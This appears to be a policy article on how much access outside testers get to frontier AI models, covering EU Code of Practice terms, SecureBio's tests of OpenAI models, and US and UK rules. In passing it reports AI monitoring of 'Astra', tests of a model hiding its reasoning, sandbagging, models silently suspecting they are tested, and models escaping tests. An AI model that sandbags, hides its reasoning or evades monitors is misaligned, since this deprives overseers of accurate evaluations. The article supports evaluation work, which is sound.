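OpenAI therefore tightened its own controls before the release. It encrypted Astra's checkpoints, so that a stolen copy would be useless without the key, and restricted who could open them. It limited internal use at first and required the model to pass alignment tests before wider use by staff. Monitors covered all uses of Astra with software tools and could call in a person to stop the work. OpenAI paused any work that didn't meet the new rules. It also further isolated its riskier research from the internet and its other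 internal networks.

OpenAI encrypted its model and restricted its own employees' use of it, but still gave SecureBio a helpful-only checkpoint, a version that doesn't refuse requests, for biology tests. This suggests that a developer can maintain strong security while giving outside testers this kind of access.

SecureBio's access to Astra is only one case, and an easier one than it looks. OpenAI raised its security mainly because of Astra's hacking ability, while the model was at the lower "High" level for biology. OpenAI calls SecureBio's version "bio-railfree", which suggests that OpenAI had removed the refusals in biology but perhaps not those in cybersecurity. SecureBio had also tested earlier OpenAI models, so its access is weak evidence of how OpenAI would treat a newcomer. OpenAI's description of the tests doesn't cover how SecureBio connected to the model, how long it had access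 or what security rules it had to follow.

The British institute was given access to Astra, but it had limited time and couldn't complete important tests of the model working as an agent. It did measure how well Astra could control and hide its reasoning. In its account, OpenAI doesn't attribute the unfinished tests to the new security rules.

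## What rules and standards require developers to provide

OpenAI voluntarily gave SecureBio a helpful-only version of GPT-6 Astra. The closest thing to a duty to provide one comes from the European Union. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", such as helping people make biological weapons or carry out large cyberattacks. The act gives little detail on how to test for these risks, so a separate document, the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, provides more. Independent experts wrote the Code, and the European Commission (2025) published it on 10 July 2025. Developers that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the act.

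### When the EU Code requires outside testers

Appendix 3.5 of the Code's safety chapter requires a developer to have qualified independent testers evaluate the model for each systemic risk, in addition to running its own tests. The developer can skip the independent testing only if one of two exemptions applies.

One exemption covers a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one. The earlier model must have been on the market before the Code was published, or have passed the Code's full risk assessment. The new model must create no materially different way for the harm to happen, score no higher on quick benchmarks for that risk, and have no other known difference that makes it materially more dangerous. Small gains in ability are allowed if they add no material risk. Developers could use this exemption for minor updates but would struggle to claim it for a model that sets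 records.

Refusals could lower the new model's score and distort the benchmark comparison. The Code's elicitation rules seem to cover these benchmarks too, so a developer that follows them should catch the problem.

The other exemption is for a developer that can't appoint a qualified tester despite an early search, such as a public call open for 20 business days. It can go ahead without outside tests, but it has to account for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

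To count as independent, a tester must not depend on the developer financially or operationally, and the developer must not control how the tester reaches its conclusions. The definition doesn't specify when a fee becomes financial dependence, so it's unclear whether the testers Google pays would qualify. It also doesn't address whether testers can publish their conclusions.

### What counts as adequate access

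Appendix 3.4 sets out what a developer's own testing teams should receive, and Appendix 3.5 extends the same terms to outsiders. According to the European Commission's text, they should get:

- "adequate" access to the model, including, as appropriate, its activations, gradients, word probabilities and chain of thought;
- access, again as appropriate, to the version or versions "with the fewest safety mitigations implemented", such as a helpful-only version "if it exists";
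- relevant information, such as the system prompt, training data and earlier test results;
- enough time, with at least 20 business days given as appropriate for most risks and methods;
- enough computing power and engineering support, including help with finding refusals that make a model look less capable than it is.

This is much more specific than a promise of "pre-deployment access", but "as appropriate" lets the developer judge first what is appropriate. "If it exists" may also excuse a developer whose training never produces a helpful-only version.

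The Code's definition of a "model" limits that excuse. In risk assessment, the word generally covers all the versions that together create the risk, including the most advanced ones with few or no safeguards. A developer that tested only its finished product would therefore have trouble arguing that it had assessed the model.

Fine-tuning isn't on the access list, but Appendix 3.2 gives it as an example of the elicitation that evaluations should use so that testers don't miss abilities or get fooled by sandbagging. It also requires testers to match the elicitation skills of whoever might misuse the model. That would be difficult without fine-tuning if the scenario is a state that steals the weights, but the developer has a better case for refusing if it is a lone user of the public product. Outside tests must also follow Appendix 3.2, so a tester has grounds to ask for fine-tuning access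 but no clear right to it.

The Code also restricts logging, which is a subject of dispute. Developers may not store or analyse an outside tester's prompts or the model's answers without the tester's express permission, but they must consider the security risks of deeper access and put suitable protections in place.

### Who signed, and what the Commission has done

*The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, from the European Commission, lists 21 signatories, including Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Amazon, Microsoft and Mistral. xAI signed only the safety chapter, which contains the access terms. Meta, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai aren't listed. A developer that hasn't signed must still obey the EU's AI Act if it offers a model in the EU, but it can show compliance in another way. Signatories can withdraw at any time.

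The duties took effect on 2 August 2025, and the Commission's power to enforce them began a year later (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025). The Commission can now evaluate models itself, restrict their sale, and fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission's evaluation unit has only 36 staff.

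The Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Developers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about their duties. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, said the Commission wanted to know how much access developers give to outside testers. She didn't name the companies that received requests. In October, Euronews identified OpenAI and Anthropic as recipients and reported that the office had found the documents they volunteered insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026).

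The Commission has therefore acted on access, but so far it is only known to have asked questions. A developer that doesn't answer risks a fine. Cornelißen's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026) reports that a Commission spokesman said in September that the Commission could recall models in extreme cases. He was responding to that summer's incidents, not to a complaint from a tester. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) notes that it's uncertain whether the act covers models that escape from a test. None of this settles which version of a model the Code entitles a tester to.

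### Three levels of access

Under the Code, "appropriate" can mean best practice, the state of the art, or something more innovative. To make this wording more concrete, Charnock and colleagues matched each standard to a level of access.

| | Level 1 | Level 2 adds | Level 3 adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard in the Code | Best practice | State of the art | More innovative |
| Access to the model | Prompting before release, checkpoints, helpful-only versions, raw chain of thought, filters on or off | Unfiltered fine-tuning, control over word choice, word probabilities, the filters' verdicts | Full activations and gradients, fine-tuning towards a custom goal, direct inspection of the filters |
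| Time | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |
| Might suit | A minor update or a low-risk model | A significant jump in ability | A step change, or a release that depends on the results |

Level 1, the minimum that Charnock and colleagues believe the Code requires, includes helpful-only versions. Most fine-tuning is in Level 2. The level shows what a tester could use, but not which version produced a particular result.

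The case for putting helpful-only versions in Level 1 rests partly on inference. Under the Code's rules for monitoring a model after release, outside testers get the versions with the fewest safeguards. Charnock and colleagues argue that testers should also get those versions before release, because the risks and costs of supplying them are probably similar. The argument is sensible and Appendix 3.4 supports it, but a developer could object that an unreleased model needs tighter protection.

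The evidence that Level 2 is already the state of the art is weaker for fine-tuning. Charnock and colleagues cite OpenAI's fine-tuning on customers' data, but that is a service for customers, not a case of an independent tester training an unreleased model. Their evidence for access to filters is better, because OpenAI and Anthropic gave the British and American government institutes several versions of their filters, along with filter scores and lists of known weaknesses. Charnock and colleagues found no case of outsiders getting Level 3 access to a closed model. They acknowledge that people can reasonably disagree about what the Code requires.

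### SecureBio's week with GPT-5.5

When SecureBio tested GPT-5.5 in April 2026, OpenAI had signed the Code and its duties were in effect, but the Commission couldn't yet enforce them.

| What the tester needs | Level | What SecureBio had |
|---|---|---|
| Checkpoints before release | 1 | Yes, two |
| Filters off | 1 | Yes, for biology |
| A helpful-only version | 1 | Unclear |
| Raw chain of thought | 1 | Unclear |
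| The system prompt and details of the safeguards | 1 | Unclear |
| At least 20 business days | 1 | No, six at most |
| Unfiltered fine-tuning | 2 | Unclear |

The test ran from Thursday 2 April to the following Thursday, which is six weekdays, or four excluding Good Friday and Easter Monday. SecureBio therefore had less than a third of the Code's example period and didn't reach Level 1, whatever the answers to the unclear items. The checkpoints it tested still refused some requests, so they weren't helpful-only versions, but OpenAI could have offered one separately.

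Missing Level 1 doesn't prove that OpenAI broke the Code. The Code gives 20 days as an example of what suits most tests, and lets the period vary with the method and how new it is. SecureBio could run established written tests in a week. In the open conversations, where refusals got in the way, a helpful-only version would probably have been more useful than extra days.

It is also not publicly known whether OpenAI was relying on SecureBio or on another tester with more time to meet its duty under Appendix 3.5. OpenAI would have found it hard to claim the exemption for similarly safe models for biology, since GPT-5.5 got the highest score SecureBio had recorded on its virology test.

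Short tests are common. Charnock and colleagues note that outside testers had only about a week with Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and METR had 10 business days with Claude Opus 5.5. Charnock and colleagues knew of no frontier developer that had given outsiders more than 20 business days. xAI's claim that its unnamed testers had more than five weeks would be an exception, if accurate.

### American and British rules

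California's Senate Bill 53, which became law in September 2025, requires large frontier developers to disclose their use of outside testers, but it doesn't require any developer to share a version of a model with them. Large frontier developers must publish a safety framework that includes how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish a summary of their risk assessments and of the extent to which outside evaluators took part. A developer that used no outside evaluators could comply by saying so.

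New York's RAISE Act takes the same approach as California's law. The governor signed it in December 2025, and the state then amended it to follow California's law closely. Under either law, a developer could report that outsiders had tested its model without disclosing that the model refused half their questions.

The White House finalised a voluntary testing framework in August 2026 but had not published it as of September, so outsiders can't tell whether it mentions versions without safeguards. CAISI's statement that developers "frequently" supply such versions remains better evidence of what American government testers get, though developers can stop supplying them at any time.

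Testing before release is also voluntary in Britain, though eWEEK reported that the government was considering a legal duty after the July incidents. The EU's experience gives some support to the AI minister's earlier doubts about legislating. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, got Anthropic's Mythos 5 three months after selected partners did, according to Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, months later* (2026). But the Commission had held its enforcement powers for only five weeks by then, and ENISA doesn't enforce the AI Act.

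If a British law required only "pre-deployment access", a developer could comply by giving testers the finished product with every safeguard on. UK AISI's 2024 list of what testers need would be a more useful starting point for such a law.

### What testers' own standards ask for

Testers have also written their own standards. AEF-1, published in 2025 by the AI Evaluator Forum, sets minimum conditions for outside evaluations, including "sufficient technical access to assess the specific system characteristics being evaluated". According to Charnock and colleagues, it also recommends giving testers, where relevant, the system prompt, information about training, the developer's own results, and known weaknesses.

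AEF-1 ties access to the purpose of the test. A tester who wants to measure a model's ability in biology probably doesn't have sufficient access if the model refuses most of the questions. The forum recommends giving testers fine-tuning access when users can fine-tune the model themselves. This is little help to someone testing a closed model for sandbagging, because the reason for fine-tuning in that case doesn't depend on what users can do.

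Apollo Research went further in May 2026. The minimum access it proposed for testing whether people could lose control of a model includes activations as well as fine-tuning, which is past Level 2 and partway into Level 3 on the scale that Charnock and colleagues use.

The main reason to give testers access to a model's activations is that the model may suspect it is being tested without writing so. Anthropic used a tool that translates a model's internal signals into words and found signs of such suspicion in 16% of cases, even though the model never expressed it. This is a good reason for access in tests for deception, but it applies less to a test of virology knowledge, where a helpful-only version would solve more of the problem.

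Apollo sees two ways for governments to set such a standard. The EU's AI Office could use its power to issue guidance on what "state of the art" access means under the Code. The United States could include access in the testing frameworks it uses when it buys AI for high-stakes work. Apollo tests models for deception and would benefit from either change, but developers use similar methods in their own tests, which suggests that the methods are worthwhile.

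### What a report has to disclose

Whatever access a tester gets, readers can interpret its results only if they know the conditions. A useful report gives at least four pieces of information:

- **The version.** This means the name of the checkpoint, whether it came before or after safety training, and how it differs from the released model.
- **The safeguards that were off.** "Reduced safeguards" is too vague.
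- **The elicitation effort.** Readers need to know about the prompts, tools, number of attempts and any fine-tuning, as well as how the tester scored refusals.
- **The dates.** They show how long the tester had and whether the developer could have changed the model afterwards.

SecureBio tested a late pre-release checkpoint of GPT-5.5 from 2 to 9 April 2026, with the biological filter off and trained refusals on, and did not systematically attempt jailbreaks. These details show why a high score on the written tests is good evidence that the model has the knowledge, but a refusal in conversation is not good evidence that it lacks it. It would also help if testers listed what they requested but did not receive, because readers otherwise can't tell whether a request was refused or never made.

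The Canadian AI Safety Institute's *What information should AI evaluators share?* adds that testers should state the purpose of a test and the kind of user it represents. Otherwise, readers may assume that a result about someone who stole the model's weights also applies to an ordinary customer, or vice versa.

The Canadian institute favours openness about methods but would withhold hazardous test questions and jailbreak details, according to a summary by the AI Security Institute. Knowing a checkpoint's name and which filters were disabled would rarely help an attacker.

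### Whether to leave access to negotiation

The think tank interface called mandatory outside assessment arguably the most contentious measure in the drafting of the EU Code, and defended it against growing opposition from industry. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), which represents leading developers, supports using outside assessments "where appropriate" and designing them to fit their purpose.

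There is a serious case for that flexibility. The right version depends on the test, and requiring a helpful-only model for every test would add risk with no benefit when testers are attacking the finished safeguards. Training methods also change quickly, so a rule might name a version that developers no longer make. A small tester with good biologists may have poor computer security, and the developer is well placed to notice. A fixed minimum could also lead developers that now share more for the sake of good relations to supply only what the law requires. SecureBio and METR have already obtained helpful-only versions through negotiation, though no law named such versions.

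When access is negotiated, the company being tested decides how hard the test will be. A tester that needs access to the next model has a reason not to complain about its access to this one, and a new tester has nothing to bargain with. ARC negotiated its access to GPT-4 and did not get the final version. When the terms are confidential, outsiders can't tell whether a restriction was a sensible security decision or just convenient for the company.

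A rule could make a helpful-only version the default for tests of dangerous abilities and let a developer depart from it if it gives a reason. Apollo's proposal for equal access works in a similar way. Appendix 3.4 of the Code already comes close to such a default. It would come closer if the AI Office issued guidance on what "as appropriate" allows and developers had to publish their reasons for withholding a version.
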